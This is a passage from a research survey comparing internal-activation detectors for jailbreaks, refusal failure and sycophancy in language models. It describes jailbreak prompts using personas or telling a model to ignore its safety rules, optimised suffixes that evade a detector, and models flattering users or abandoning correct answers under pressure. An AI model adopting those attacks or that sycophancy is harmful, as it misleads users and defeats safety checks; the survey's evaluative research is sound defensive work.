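Using the same base models makes the comparison fairer, but the training data still differed. SIREN trained on the training portions of these seven benchmarks, so it could learn each benchmark's definition of harmful, while the guard models came with their own. Fine-tuning a guard model on the same portions would show how much of the gap comes from the hidden states. SIREN also beat the guard models on Think, a set of reasoning texts it had not trained on, which suggests familiarity with the benchmarks does not explain the whole gap.

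Think also shows that a hidden-state detector may depend little on the cause of a response. Its texts came from three reasoning models, but SIREN used the hidden states of other models as they processed the finished text. SIREN therefore had no access to whatever went wrong inside the model that wrote a harmful passage.

Selecting "safety neurons" mainly reduces how many numbers the probe needs. With Llama-3.2-1B, a strict threshold kept 571 of 32,706 numbers and gave an F1 of 84.0%. A looser one kept 4,214 and gave 85.8%, and the loosest gave 85.7%. A few hundred numbers are therefore enough for most of the performance. This doesn't show that they produce safe behaviour, despite the name, because a network can encode the same information in many places.

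Sentinel, a detector by Liu and colleagues, runs before the model answers and uses the hidden state of the prompt's last token. The researchers train a small non-linear probe at each layer, then record how its scores change when they reword harmful prompts in various ways. They drop layers that respond much like one they have already chosen, and train a final classifier on the rest.

Sentinel was trained on a narrow topic, with 1,000 prompts derived from sexually explicit images and 1,000 harmless descriptions of scenes at home. On four test sets, its average accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B was 0.937, compared with 0.583 for Llama-Guard-3-8B and 0.824 for a text classifier trained to recognise explicit content. Three of those sets consist largely or entirely of explicit or otherwise disturbing prompts, similar to Sentinel's training data. The fourth is less similar, mixing tweets, harmful requests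 and synthetic text. Much of Sentinel's advantage over the text classifier disappeared on this set, where its accuracy was between 0.837 and 0.845 depending on the model, and the classifier's was 0.837.

The layer-by-layer results also suggest that the wording of the prompts explains part of the probe's score. In Qwen3-4B, the probe could barely separate the training classes before the first layer but separated them well immediately after it. Before the first layer, the last token's vector contains nothing about the rest of the prompt. A single layer can bring in information about the other words but leaves little room for complex interpretation. Strong separation this early would be expected if the two classes used different vocabulary.

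### Where an account of mechanism begins

A mechanism-level method takes its features from a stated account of which internal parts produce the behaviour and how they interact. A detector does not meet this definition if its builders would have chosen the same features even if the account were wrong. In that case, a good score cannot support the account.

Sentinel fails this check. Liu and colleagues propose that many jailbreaks succeed because the middle layers register harmful intent but the later layers do not act on it. However, they choose Sentinel's layers by how well the probes perform and how little the layers duplicate each other, so they would choose the same layers even if later layers had never received the information. SIREN fails similarly because it selects its neurons by their weights in probes.

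Features based on attention carry a modest claim. An attention head is a part of a layer that copies information between tokens. Its output at token $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at an earlier token, $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $W_{OV}$ is a matrix that determines what the head copies. The attention baseline that Sun and colleagues use for sycophancy rests on the idea that the user's opinion influences the answer by this route. But attention weights show only where a head takes information from, and if $W_{OV}$ shrinks the vector almost to nothing, a large weight has little effect.

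Entropy at intermediate layers is weaker evidence about mechanism. Nikolenko and colleagues found that their entropy trends usually separated harmful prompts from harmless ones better partway through the network than at the last layer. On Gemma-7b, the rank correlation between entropy and position in the prompt had a mean AUROC of 0.796 about two-thirds of the way through the network and 0.458 at the end. The difference was much smaller on Qwen3-8B, at 0.752 and 0.743. These results suggest which layers to examine, but they don't identify the components that produce the trend. Harmful prompts are also associated with falling entropy in the Llama and Qwen models but rising entropy in Gemma, and the researchers used data to set the direction for each model.

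Nikolenko and colleagues also tested harmless prompts from JailbreakBench that resemble harmful ones. The mean AUROC of their best feature fell from 0.941 to 0.348 on Llama-3.1-8B and to 0.347 on Qwen3-8B, so the harmless look-alikes usually scored higher than the harmful prompts. They conclude that the feature responds to how a prompt is put together rather than to whether its meaning is harmful, and they present it as a diagnostic finding rather than a finished detector.

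Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, give a much more specific account. They identify attention heads in the middle layers that stay active when a jailbreak succeeds, and argue that these heads help preserve a sign of harm inside the network. Their detector selects from all the internal measurements they recorded, not just those heads. It looks for measurements whose values overlap little between harmful and harmless examples, and combines the strongest ones into a score. They call the method training-free because it fits no classifier, but choosing the measurements still requires labelled examples.

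With Llama-3-8B, the detector had an average F1 of 0.888 over ten datasets, compared with 0.880 for the guard model WildGuard and 0.797 for counting the model's own refusals as detections. With the other six models, the detector scored between 0.752 and 0.860, below WildGuard. The results show that internal activity can reveal harmful prompts that a model fails to refuse. They are weak evidence for the account of particular heads, because the detector could have used the same measurements without that account. A more direct test would restrict the detector to the named heads and compare it with one restricted to the same number of other heads.

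LLMScan, an earlier detector by Zhang, Goh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMSCAN*, changes parts of the computation and measures the effect. It replaces the prompt's tokens one at a time with a dash and records how far a selection of attention scores move. It also skips each layer $\ell$ in turn and records the change in a logit for the first token of the response:

$$CE_{x,\ell} = \text{logit}_0 - \text{logit}_0^{-\ell}$$

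A small classifier receives five statistics summarising the tokens' effects and one number per layer, or 37 numbers for a 32-layer model. Analysing a 50-token prompt on such a model takes up to 82 extra runs, some of them partial. SIREN and Sentinel, which came later, need only one run.

LLMScan does measure causal effects, since skipping a layer shows how much the first token depends on that layer. But the detector is based only on the idea that a network behaves differently when it misbehaves, which almost any successful internal detector would appear to confirm. The classifier still learns from labels which patterns accompany misbehaviour.

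Zhang and colleagues report an average AUROC above 0.98 across lies, jailbreaks, toxic responses and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. In one example of a lie, the prompt includes the instruction "Answer the following question with a lie", and the model says that the capital of the Roman Republic was Paris. If only the lying cases contain such an instruction, a search for the word "lie" would separate them perfectly from the other cases. Some of the baselines used internal information, but none tested whether the prompt's wording could explain the result.

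Interpreting a network through SAE features assumes that the network encodes what it is processing as combinations of many separate concepts, and that the autoencoder has found some of them. One feature might respond to mentions of living rooms, another to laboratory equipment. Knowing which features are active doesn't reveal how they lead to a response.

A circuit is an account of that process, listing the parts that produce a behaviour and the connections between them. As Yin and colleagues describe, ACDC (Conmy et al., 2023) finds circuits by replacing internal values and removing connections that contribute little, and later work uses SAE features as the parts. A detector built from a circuit would fully meet the definition if it measured whether the circuit's parts were interacting as the account predicts. Sun and colleagues' parcels fall between individual SAE features and circuits.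 They describe groups of features and how the groups vary together, but two groups can vary together without either causing the other to change.

### Do SAE features beat plain probes?

An SAE computes its features from the hidden state, so it can't add information, but it might make the existing information easier for a probe to use. If a few features correspond to the concept the probe must learn, the probe should need fewer examples and be less likely to rely on irrelevant details.

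Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification tasks with Gemma-2-9B, and repeated the main experiments with Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks ranged from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose averages differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. The baselines were five kinds of classifier trained directly on the hidden states.

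Picking the best of many detectors by test score would favour the group with more detectors. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the method with the highest AUROC on validation data for each task, and only then measured it on test data. They did this once with SAE probes included and once without. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the highest validation AUROC in 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

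SAE features also gave no meaningful average gain under harder conditions, where they might have helped most. The researchers reduced the training set to as few as two examples, made one class rare and flipped up to half of the labels. On eight tasks where the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance in language, SAE probes often did worse than plain logistic regression. On two of those tasks, removing features whose descriptions seemed irrelevant raised AUROC slightly, by 0.024 and 0.052. The probes had apparently picked up accidental patterns even though their features were interpretable.

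*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion in a different way. It tested how well methods detected hundreds of concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using texts that a language model had written to include or leave out each concept. The test set also had difficult negatives, which used a related word in a different sense. For example, a text about a savings bank could test a detector for river banks. Difference-in-means was among the best methods, and SAEs were not competitive.

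Each side had an advantage in that comparison. The supervised methods learned each concept from 144 labelled examples, whereas the SAE learned its features without labels. But Wu and colleagues took the concepts from descriptions of the SAE's own features, so the SAE should have had a matching feature for each one. The result from Kantamneni and colleagues is stronger evidence about detectors of harmful behaviour, because their SAE probes also used labels.

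Defenders of SAEs have replied that these tests measure the wrong thing. *Position* (2025) accepts that SAEs may be less effective when researchers already know the concept they want to detect, but argues that they are powerful tools for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for, such as an unexpected cue that biases a classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried some uses of this kind, including finding accidental correlations and poor-quality data, and got similar results with simpler methods. SAEs may still be useful for exploratory work, but researchers have already named and labelled refusal failure, sycophancy and social bias. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a direct response to *AxBench*, argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering, which means changing a model's internal activity to push its output towards a concept. Success at steering would be a good reason to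 study SAE features, but it wouldn't overturn the detection results.

### The plain probe as a baseline

When a mechanism-level detector beats a text classifier, the gain has two possible sources. A plain probe on the same model's hidden states separates them:

$$S_{\text{mechanism}} - S_{\text{text}} = (S_{\text{probe}} - S_{\text{text}}) + (S_{\text{mechanism}} - S_{\text{probe}})$$

Here $S$ is each detector's score on the same test. The first bracket measures what internal access adds, and the second measures what the account of mechanism adds. If the text classifier scored 0.80, the probe 0.95 and the mechanism-level detector 0.96, nearly all of the improvement would come from internal access.

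The split between baseline and mechanism-level methods depends on how good the probe is. On Qwen3-4B, Jiao and colleagues' best single-layer probes had an average F1 of about 79%, while SIREN reached 86.7% by combining layers. SIREN does not explain how harmful responses arise. A mechanism-level detector with an F1 of 84% would therefore outperform the single-layer probes but not SIREN. For this reason, the probe should have access to the same layers and tokens as the detector it is used to test.

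Sun and colleagues ran such a probe only for social bias, so we can't tell from their results how much of their detector's advantage on refusal failure and sycophancy the probe would have matched.

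## Jailbreaks: attack prompts, harmful compliance and visible refusals

Papers use "jailbreak detection" to mean detecting at least three things. Some detectors flag harmful requests, however the user words them. Others flag the method used to disguise a request, such as role-play or an added string of characters. A third group flags responses that comply with a harmful request.

The test set limits which of these targets researchers can measure. AdvBench consists of direct harmful requests, so a detector of harmful requests should flag every prompt and a detector of disguise should flag none. Only the responses fall into two classes, because the model refuses some requests and complies with others. A mixture of attack prompts and ordinary user prompts can test a prompt-level detector, but it can't show whether the model obeyed the attacks.

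### Harm or disguise

Most jailbreak prompts are both harmful and disguised, while most ordinary prompts are neither. A detector trained on the two groups can therefore do well by learning either property. Finding out which one it has learned requires testing it on harmful requests in plain wording and harmless requests in disguise. The table gives made-up average scores for two detectors.

| Content | Form | Example | Detector A | Detector B |
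|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Disguised | A film scene with a message that tricks a colleague out of a password | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Harmful | Plain | A message that tricks a colleague out of a password | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Harmless | Disguised | A film scene with a birthday message | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Harmless | Plain | A birthday message | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A test that uses only the top and bottom rows can't tell these detectors apart. With all four rows, the effect of harm is the average change in score when the content becomes harmful and the form stays the same. The effect of disguise is the average change when the form becomes disguised and the content stays the same:

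$$E_{\text{harm}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{HD} - s_{ND}) + (s_{HP} - s_{NP})\big]$$

$$E_{\text{disguise}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{HD} - s_{HP}) + (s_{ND} - s_{NP})\big]$$

$H$ and $N$ stand for harmful and harmless content, and $D$ and $P$ for disguised and plain form. Detector A has a harm effect of 0.7 and a disguise effect of 0.1. Detector B has a harm effect of 0.1 and a disguise effect of 0.7, so it would block a screenwriter's innocent scene and let a plain harmful request through. Such controls can change a result completely. For example, the entropy feature of Nikolenko and colleagues fell below chance once the harmless prompts resembled the harmful ones.

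Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, compared only jailbreak prompts with benign ones. They ran both on eight models. At each layer, they stacked the hidden states of all prompts into a three-dimensional array $X$, indexed by prompt $n$, token position $t$ and place in the hidden state $k$. They then approximated the array with 20 patterns:

$$X_{ntk} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{20} a_{nr}\, b_{tr}\, c_{kr}$$

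The 20 values $a_{n1}, \dots, a_{n20}$ describe how strongly each pattern appears in prompt $n$. A small classifier uses them to predict whether the prompt is a jailbreak. F1 was consistently high across the models, and jailbreak and non-jailbreak prompts became separable in early layers.

Kadali and Papalexakis conclude that adversarial intent leaves a stable trace inside the network. Their classifier may instead be detecting shared wording, since their jailbreak prompts mostly tell the model to adopt a persona, play a role or ignore its safety rules, and such prompts use many of the same words. The paper includes no word-count or perplexity baseline to test this. The classifier also separated jailbreaks from other prompts in base models such as GPT-J-6B. It can't have detected a breakdown of refusal there, because those models have had no safety training and never learned to refuse. The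 researchers caution that good separation at a layer doesn't mean the layer causes the jailbreak.

They also used the classifiers to choose layers to skip while the model was running, in a version of Llama-3.1-8B from which other developers had removed the safety behaviour. With those layers skipped, 78 of 100 jailbreak prompts did not produce a harmful completion, and 94 of 100 benign prompts still got a normal answer. These figures measure blocking rather than detection, and truncated or incoherent text counted as a successful block. The paper gives no success rate for the same jailbreaks without skipping, so the method stopped at most 78. The training and test jailbreak prompts also came from the same collection, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of attack.

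### Half of the two-by-two, and a plain probe

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, ran the harmful half of the two-by-two design for one kind of attack, which adds an optimised suffix to a request. They assembled 850 different harmful requests and scored each with and without the suffix. The detector was MTK, short for manifold trajectory kinetics, which compares a new prompt with 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. At each layer, MTK sorts the reference prompts by how close their hidden states are to the new prompt's, and averages the ranks of the $k$ nearest harmless ones:

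$$r_\ell = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j$$

Here $m_j$ is the number of harmful reference prompts that are closer than the $j$-th harmless one. With $k = 2$, the result is 1.5 if the two closest reference prompts are both harmless, and 5.5 if three harmful prompts are closer than the first harmless one and five are closer than the second. An isolation forest, a standard outlier-detection method, then flags prompts whose ranks change unusually across the layers.

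The suffix made harmful requests harder for MTK to detect in three of the four models. On Llama-3-8B, MTK's AUROC was 0.986 without the suffix and 0.851 with it. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, MTK caught 97% of the harmful requests without the suffix and less than 1% with it. AUROC also fell on Llama-2-7B, from 0.979 to 0.940, and on Vicuna-7B, from 0.781 to 0.745. On Mistral-7B, it was 0.978 with and without the suffix. If MTK had only learned to recognise the suffix, it would have detected harmful requests better when the suffix was present.

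Windowed perplexity, the text baseline, does depend on the suffix. On the original version of this attack, its AUROC was 1.000 with three of the models and 0.726 with Vicuna. It would presumably also give a high score to a harmless request with the same suffix, such as one for a birthday message, but Tehabsim and colleagues did not test this.

A high AUROC for MTK is weak evidence that it detects harm. On every model except Mistral, prompts with the suffix had fewer harmful reference prompts near them than ordinary harmless prompts did. MTK still ranked them as suspicious because their pattern was unusual.

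The same study included a linear probe trained on MTK's own 1,600 reference prompts. The table gives the mean AUROC over twelve sets of attack prompts.

| Model | MTK | Linear probe | Windowed perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.935 | 0.950 | 0.574 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.962 | 0.938 | 0.595 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.943 | 0.881 | 0.588 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.912 | 0.889 | 0.521 |

MTK scores more than 0.35 higher than perplexity on every model, but its largest gain over the probe is 0.062, and on Llama-2 the probe did better. Even the gains over the probe may be overstated, because MTK's results depend on a random seed, which determines the reference prompts among other things. When Tehabsim and colleagues tried 50 seeds per model, the seed in the released code ranked first on three models and second on Llama-2. The detectors also mostly miss some kinds of attack at low false-positive rates,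 which the averages don't show.

### NeuroCogMap's refusal-failure scores

Sun and colleagues work on the third target, compliance. Each of their cases is a harmful request with the model's response, and the label records whether the model refused or complied. Their detector condenses the parcel measurements into 12 numbers for a logistic regression. Averaged over AdvBench and JBB-Behaviors, its AUROC was 0.992 on Gemma2-2B and 0.990 on Gemma2-9B-IT, above all three baselines. The paper plots the baselines' scores for these models and states them as numbers only for Llama-3.1-8B:

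| Detector | AdvBench | JBB-Behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroCogMap | 0.984 | 0.953 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.842 |
| Logits SVM (first-token probabilities) | 0.486 | 0.570 |
| SmoothLLM (altered prompts) | 0.485 | 0.521 |

All three baselines come from research on detecting or defending against attack prompts, so Sun and colleagues use them for a different target. NeuroCogMap's detector also uses internal activity from the whole response, which provides far more evidence about what the model did.

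Every request in the design is harmful, so the detector can't do well just by recognising a harmful topic. That is the design's one clear advantage over a mixture of attacks and ordinary prompts.

Sun and colleagues interpret refusal failure as a shift from control to carrying out the task. When the model refused, parcels labelled "Legal-Moral Evaluation" and "Privacy and Refusal Engine" were more active, and the activity of "Negative-Motivation Detector" was more closely linked to that of "Negation and Self-Reference". When the model complied, "Illicit Behaviour Processing" and "Concrete Action Processing" were more active, and "Idea and Plan Detection" was more closely linked to "Procedural Guidance".

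They also sort the model's capabilities into four levels, from perception to application. The differences were concentrated at the application level, which they take as a sign that the model understood the harmful content but failed to control its response. They conclude from the detection scores that refusal failure is easier to detect as a structured breakdown of control than as a general change in surprise, early token probabilities or sensitivity to altered prompts.

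A simpler explanation is that the parcels respond to the words of the answer. A refusal such as "I can't help with that because it is illegal" contains a negation, a reference to the speaker and a legal reason. A compliant answer is more likely to contain plans, steps and actions. The parcels' labels come from a language model's descriptions of the texts that activate them most, and the detector measures the parcels while the model writes the answer. These two kinds of text should therefore produce roughly the reported pattern, whatever made the model refuse or comply.

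To test this, researchers could take refusals and compliant answers written by a different model, run them through Gemma or Llama as finished text, and apply the same detector. If the detector still separated refusals from compliant answers, its score would not depend on a breakdown of control in the model under study. SIREN's results on the Think texts suggest that it could well do so.

### What a phrase list might score

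Refusals tend to open with recognisable phrases, so the obvious rival is a detector that flags every response without one. Such a detector has only two possible scores, and its AUROC is the average of the TPR and the share of refusals it correctly leaves alone:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{TPR} + (1 - \text{FPR})}{2}$$

If 1% of refusals lacked a listed phrase and 1% of compliant answers contained one, the AUROC would be 0.99, about the same as NeuroCogMap's average on the Gemma models. If both rates were 5%, the AUROC would be 0.95, close to NeuroCogMap's score on JBB-Behaviors with Llama.

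Error rates this low are plausible for Gemma2-9B-IT, which is trained as an assistant and probably refuses in fairly uniform language. Gemma2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B are base models, so their refusals may vary more. A text classifier might therefore match NeuroCogMap on one model and fall well short on another. Sun and colleagues ran neither a text classifier nor a hidden-state probe for refusal failure, although they used hidden-state probes for hallucination and social bias in the same paper.

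The number of failures also matters. Sun and colleagues mention that refusal rates were already near their ceiling in some settings. If a model refused 98% of the 520 AdvBench requests, it would fail on only about 10, or two in each of the five test folds. An AUROC of 0.99 would then depend on how the detector ranked those few responses.

In ordinary use, most requests are harmless and a normal answer complies with them. A detector that has only learned to tell refusals from compliance might flag a soup recipe because it lists steps. The refusal-failure tests contained only harmful requests, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations is unknown. A fuller test would include refusals and compliant answers to both harmful and harmless requests, and the detector should flag only compliant answers to harmful requests. Hidden states during the answer also carry information about the request,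 so NeuroCogMap's detector might learn this distinction if its training data included harmless requests. A text classifier would need both the request and the response as input.

### When compliance is not actionable harm

Results also depend on what the labels count as harmful. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 completions labelled harmful by the automated judge from HarmBench, a test suite for harmful compliance. Only 3 met their stricter test of actionable harm. If the 40 were a random sample, the true share of the judge's harmful labels that meet this test could plausibly be about 3% to 20%. They didn't check completions the judge had labelled harmless, so the check doesn't measure how many harmful ones it missed. They treat their detection rates as the share of attack prompts flagged and make no claim about how much harm the detectors would prevent.

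A completion can fail the stricter test even if the judge didn't simply make a mistake. A small model may agree to a harmful request and then give vague or useless advice. A researcher who studies refusal would count this as a failure, because the model should have declined, but it may hardly matter to someone estimating danger to the public.

The choice between these standards can change a detector's score even if the detector stays the same. Suppose a test set has 40 refusals and 40 compliant answers, and a detector ranks every compliant answer above every refusal but orders the compliant answers at random. With compliance as the label, its AUROC is 1. Now suppose that only 3 of the 40 compliant answers contain actionable harm, as in the audit. The other 37 join the refusals, which makes 77 harmless cases. Each harmful answer ranks above all 40 refusals and, on average, above half of the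 other 37:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{40 + 18.5}{77} \approx 0.76$$

The 3-of-40 result can't be applied directly to Sun and colleagues' labels, which came from a different judge and different responses. Sun and colleagues define a refusal failure as a response with helpful harmful content, which is closer to the stricter standard. But their default limit was 128 tokens per response, or roughly 100 English words. If that limit applied in the detection tests, the responses had little room for usable detail.

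Their human check of the labels measured exact agreement and a coarser agreement on whether a response was normal or faulty. The coarser measure leaves out partial refusals, ambiguous responses and cases where the three annotators had no majority. Some of these responses, such as an apology followed by harmful instructions, would best test the detector. Running a detector on hand-labelled examples of them, and of answers that agree to help but contain nothing harmful, could show whether it recognises harmful compliance or only the absence of a refusal.

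## Sycophancy: a behaviour defined by a comparison

A user shares a poem with an assistant and adds, "I'm proudest of the last verse." The assistant replies, "The last verse is the strongest part." The reply is sincere if the assistant would have picked out that verse without the user's comment, and sycophantic if it would have criticised it. A reader can usually identify a refusal failure from the request and the response, but identifying sycophancy here also requires knowing how the assistant would have replied had the user not made the comment.

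Two assistants can therefore produce identical conversations and deserve different labels. The table gives made-up probabilities that each assistant praises the last verse.

| Assistant | Without the user's remark ($p_0$) | With the remark ($p_1$) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The remark hardly affects A but triples the chance that B praises the verse. If the remark never discourages praise, the share of praising replies that it caused is

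$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

This is about 6% for A and 67% for B. Nobody can say which of B's replies make up the 67%, because the software draws tokens at random. Researchers therefore label responses by a rule, usually that a response is sycophantic if it differs from what the model says without the cue. Any such rule mislabels some responses, which limits the score that even an excellent detector can reach.

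Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, argue that the usual definition of sycophancy is causal: the same model, given the same content, would have responded differently if the user had expressed a different view. To measure the effect, they add opposite remarks to the same prompt, such as "I think maybe it's A" and "I think it's not A", and compare how often the model picks A:

$$S = \log_{10}\frac{P(A \mid \text{nudge towards } A) + \tau}{P(A \mid \text{nudge away from } A) + \tau}$$

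The tiny constant $\tau$ prevents division by zero. A model that picks A for 80% of prompts after one remark and 40% after the other scores 0.30, and a score of 1 means a tenfold difference. On the task of choosing the better of two answers, Mistral Large 3 averaged 1.35 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.25. These scores describe a model's behaviour over 500 prompts, but a detector has to judge a single response.

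A wrong answer that matches the user's view can come from ignorance rather than sycophancy. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a mistaken user who argues for up to 25 turns, and checked whether the tested model gave the correct position in its first reply. On 100 questions with a false premise, Olmo3-7b-Instruct failed this check 37 times and GPT-5.6 Terra failed it twice. Those failures are not evidence of sycophancy. GPT-5.6 Terra later gave way to the simulated user on 63 of the 98 questions it had first answered correctly.

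### Sycophancy-Eval and NeuroCogMap's scores

Sun and colleagues use two settings of Sycophancy-Eval, a public benchmark from Anthropic. The Answer setting pairs a neutral factual question with versions in which the user doubts the correct answer or suggests a wrong one. A response is sycophantic if the model first answered correctly and then switches to the user's wrong suggestion. The Feedback setting asks for comments on an argument, a poem or a mathematical solution, with or without a remark such as "I wrote this". A response is sycophantic if the comments are more flattering with the remark than without it. Feedback labels are harder to assign, because someone has to judge whether one review is more flattering than another, and almost any change to a prompt can change the review slightly.

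The table gives the AUROC of NeuroCogMap's detector and its three baselines.

| Model and setting | NeuroCogMap | Perplexity | Self-consistency | Attention to user's opinion | Lead over best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, Answer | 0.685 | 0.571 | 0.651 | 0.647 | 0.034 |
| Gemma2-2B, Feedback | 0.646 | 0.543 | 0.539 | 0.582 | 0.064 |
| Gemma2-9B-IT, Answer | 0.617 | 0.595 | 0.479 | 0.560 | 0.022 |
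| Gemma2-9B-IT, Feedback | 0.696 | 0.523 | 0.560 | 0.649 | 0.047 |

NeuroCogMap's detector has the highest score in every row, but its lead is at most 0.064. The benchmark has 7,268 records for Answer and 8,500 for Feedback. If the tests used all of them and the records were independent, the sampling error of each AUROC would be roughly 0.01, or larger if several records came from the same question. The lead of 0.022 is therefore hard to distinguish from chance, but the larger leads are probably real.

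AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.7 are too low for acting on single responses. If the detector's scores for sycophantic and other responses follow bell curves with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.6 means catching about 18% of sycophantic responses at a false-positive rate of 10%, and an AUROC of 0.7 means catching about 29%. Gemma2-2B gave sycophantic responses 28.4% of the time in the Answer setting, so 1,000 responses would include 284 sycophantic ones. At the same false-positive rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.685 would flag about 78 of those and 72 of the 716 others. It could help a reviewer decide which conversations to read first, but if it were used to show warnings to users, almost half the warnings would be wrong and most sycophantic responses would get none.

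Sun and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is easier to detect from widespread disruption of internal control than from likelihood, consistency or attention. But the label depends on comparing the model's behaviour with and without the cue, and every detector in the table lacks half of that comparison. NeuroCogMap's features come from the response to the prompt with the cue, and the self-consistency samples and attention weights come from that prompt too. For Feedback, the perplexity baseline receives the neutral response but measures its likelihood after the cue, not without it. The scores therefore show which detector best predicts the label from half of the comparison.

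The detector may also be using differences that have little to do with social pressure. In the Answer setting, every sycophantic response is factually wrong, so signs of a false answer would help the detector. In the Feedback setting, Gemma2-2B's parcels labelled "Legal-Moral Evaluation" and "Social Norm Reasoning" were more active during independent responses, and "Self-Pride Recognition" and "Mathematical Reasoning Core" during sycophantic ones. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a weakening of independent judgement. But the setting mixes arguments, poems and mathematics, and if the model flatters some kinds of work more than others, parcels that respond to the subject will also differ in activity between sycophantic and independent responses. This explanation doesn't fully fit the pattern, since "Modular Arithmetic Reasoner" was more active during independent responses. Testing the detector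 separately on each kind of work would prevent differences in subject from affecting the result.

### A likelihood baseline that makes the comparison

None of these baselines measures how much the user's opinion changes the probability of the answer. A baseline that does so would fit the definition much better. This is a proposal rather than a published result, and the SWAY score is its nearest relative. Let $y$ be the model's answer, $x_u$ the prompt with the user's opinion and $x_0$ the same prompt without it:

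$$\Delta(y) = \log p(y \mid x_u) - \log p(y \mid x_0)$$

Suppose a user suggests the answer "Sydney", and the suggestion raises the model's probability of giving that answer from 0.05 to 0.60. The score is $\log 12$, or about 2.5. Another model might usually get the question wrong anyway, so that the suggestion raises its probability of answering "Sydney" only from 0.50 to 0.60. Its score is about 0.2. A detector that uses only the probability after the suggestion gets 0.60 in both cases and can't tell them apart.

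Computing $\Delta$ takes one extra run of the same answer through the model with the opinion removed. It requires the log-probabilities of a chosen text but no hidden states. The score could be misleading for long responses. For example, a review that opens with "You should be proud of this" becomes more likely once the user mentions being proud, even if its judgement of the poem stays the same. Scoring only a short verdict would reduce this effect, and so would comparing two opposite opinions, as Bhalla and Gligorić do. The score would also rise if the user gave a sound argument, so it suits tests in which the user adds only an opinion.

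This baseline might be hard to beat in the Answer setting, because the label depends on what the model says without the cue. It is still a fair baseline. Anyone who can record hidden states can also run the prompt twice, so a detector that needs hidden states should have to beat it.

A weaker likelihood baseline appears in work by Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026), in *The Hypocrisy Gap*. They used questions from Sycophancy-Eval in which the user asserts a wrong answer, and asked the model to explain its reasoning and end with a fixed phrase saying whether the user was correct. The baseline is the difference in log-probability between the two possible phrases, measured before the model writes anything. Their own method trains a sparse linear probe on SAE features to separate true claims from false ones in neutral prompts. The direction the probe learns gives a score $T$ for the true claim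 in a neutral prompt and a score $F$ for the model's explanation under pressure. After standardising both, they compute

$$H = T - F$$

A high $H$ means the internal activity looked closer to "true" in the neutral prompt than in the explanation. The table gives AUROC for detecting agreement with the user, with 5th to 95th percentile intervals.

| Model | Log-probability difference | Hypocrisy Gap ($H$) |
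|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 0.421 (0.374–0.474) | 0.731 (0.685–0.776) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.453 (0.387–0.515) | 0.549 (0.486–0.614) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.499 (0.433–0.564) | 0.587 (0.520–0.647) |

$H$ combines a neutral prompt with a pressured one and includes hidden states from the model's explanation. The baseline uses only the pressured prompt and can't use those hidden states, so the gap between their scores doesn't show that likelihoods carry little information about sycophancy. $H$ also averages over every token the model writes, including the final phrase that determines the label. A text search for that phrase would score 1, so 0.549 and 0.587 are low scores for a method that includes it.

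### Stance reversals in the response text

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, built the comparison into their data collection. They chose 600 everyday topics without a correct answer, such as whether cleaning up after pets is good or bad, and asked each of 17 models about each topic 30 times. If at least 80% of the responses agreed, they took that majority view as the model's anchor. In a new conversation, the user stated the opposite preference without giving a reason, and the researchers collected another 30 responses. A response that followed the user's preference counted as a reversal. This produced 290,460 labelled responses.

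Reversal rates ranged from 5.3% for Gemini-3-Flash to 55.7% for Mistral-7B. Jiang and colleagues argue that a reversal can only reflect sycophancy, because the user adds no new information. But the 80% rule allows up to a fifth of a model's neutral responses to contradict its anchor. If a model contradicts its anchor 5% of the time without any cue, a reversal rate of 5% is no evidence of sycophancy. The lowest rates may therefore be mostly ordinary variation, though variation can't explain rates near 50%.

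Their detectors receive only the response, not the user's message or the model's name. To remove easy clues, the researchers told the models not to mention the user or the user's preference. They also kept the training and test topics separate. The table gives the average AUROC over five model families.

| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, a small language model fine-tuned on the labels | 0.701 |
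| Word and character counts with logistic regression | 0.606 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a judge | 0.590 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a judge | 0.536 |
| Likelihood under GPT-2-large | 0.531 |
| Entropy under GPT-2-large | 0.519 |

RoBERTa-large ranged from 0.881 on Mistral responses to 0.597 on Gemini responses. The two GPT-2 rows measure how predictable the text is to an unrelated older model, so they are weak evidence of how a likelihood baseline would perform using the responding model's own probabilities.

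A response alone can reveal something about a comparison, possibly because reversals often produce unusual opinions. Most models would presumably describe cleaning up after pets as good, so a response that calls it bad probably follows a user's preference. A pretrained text classifier could recognise unusual opinions even on topics absent from its training data. It would then flag a model that expressed an unusual view whatever the user preferred, and miss one that dropped an unusual view to agree with the user.

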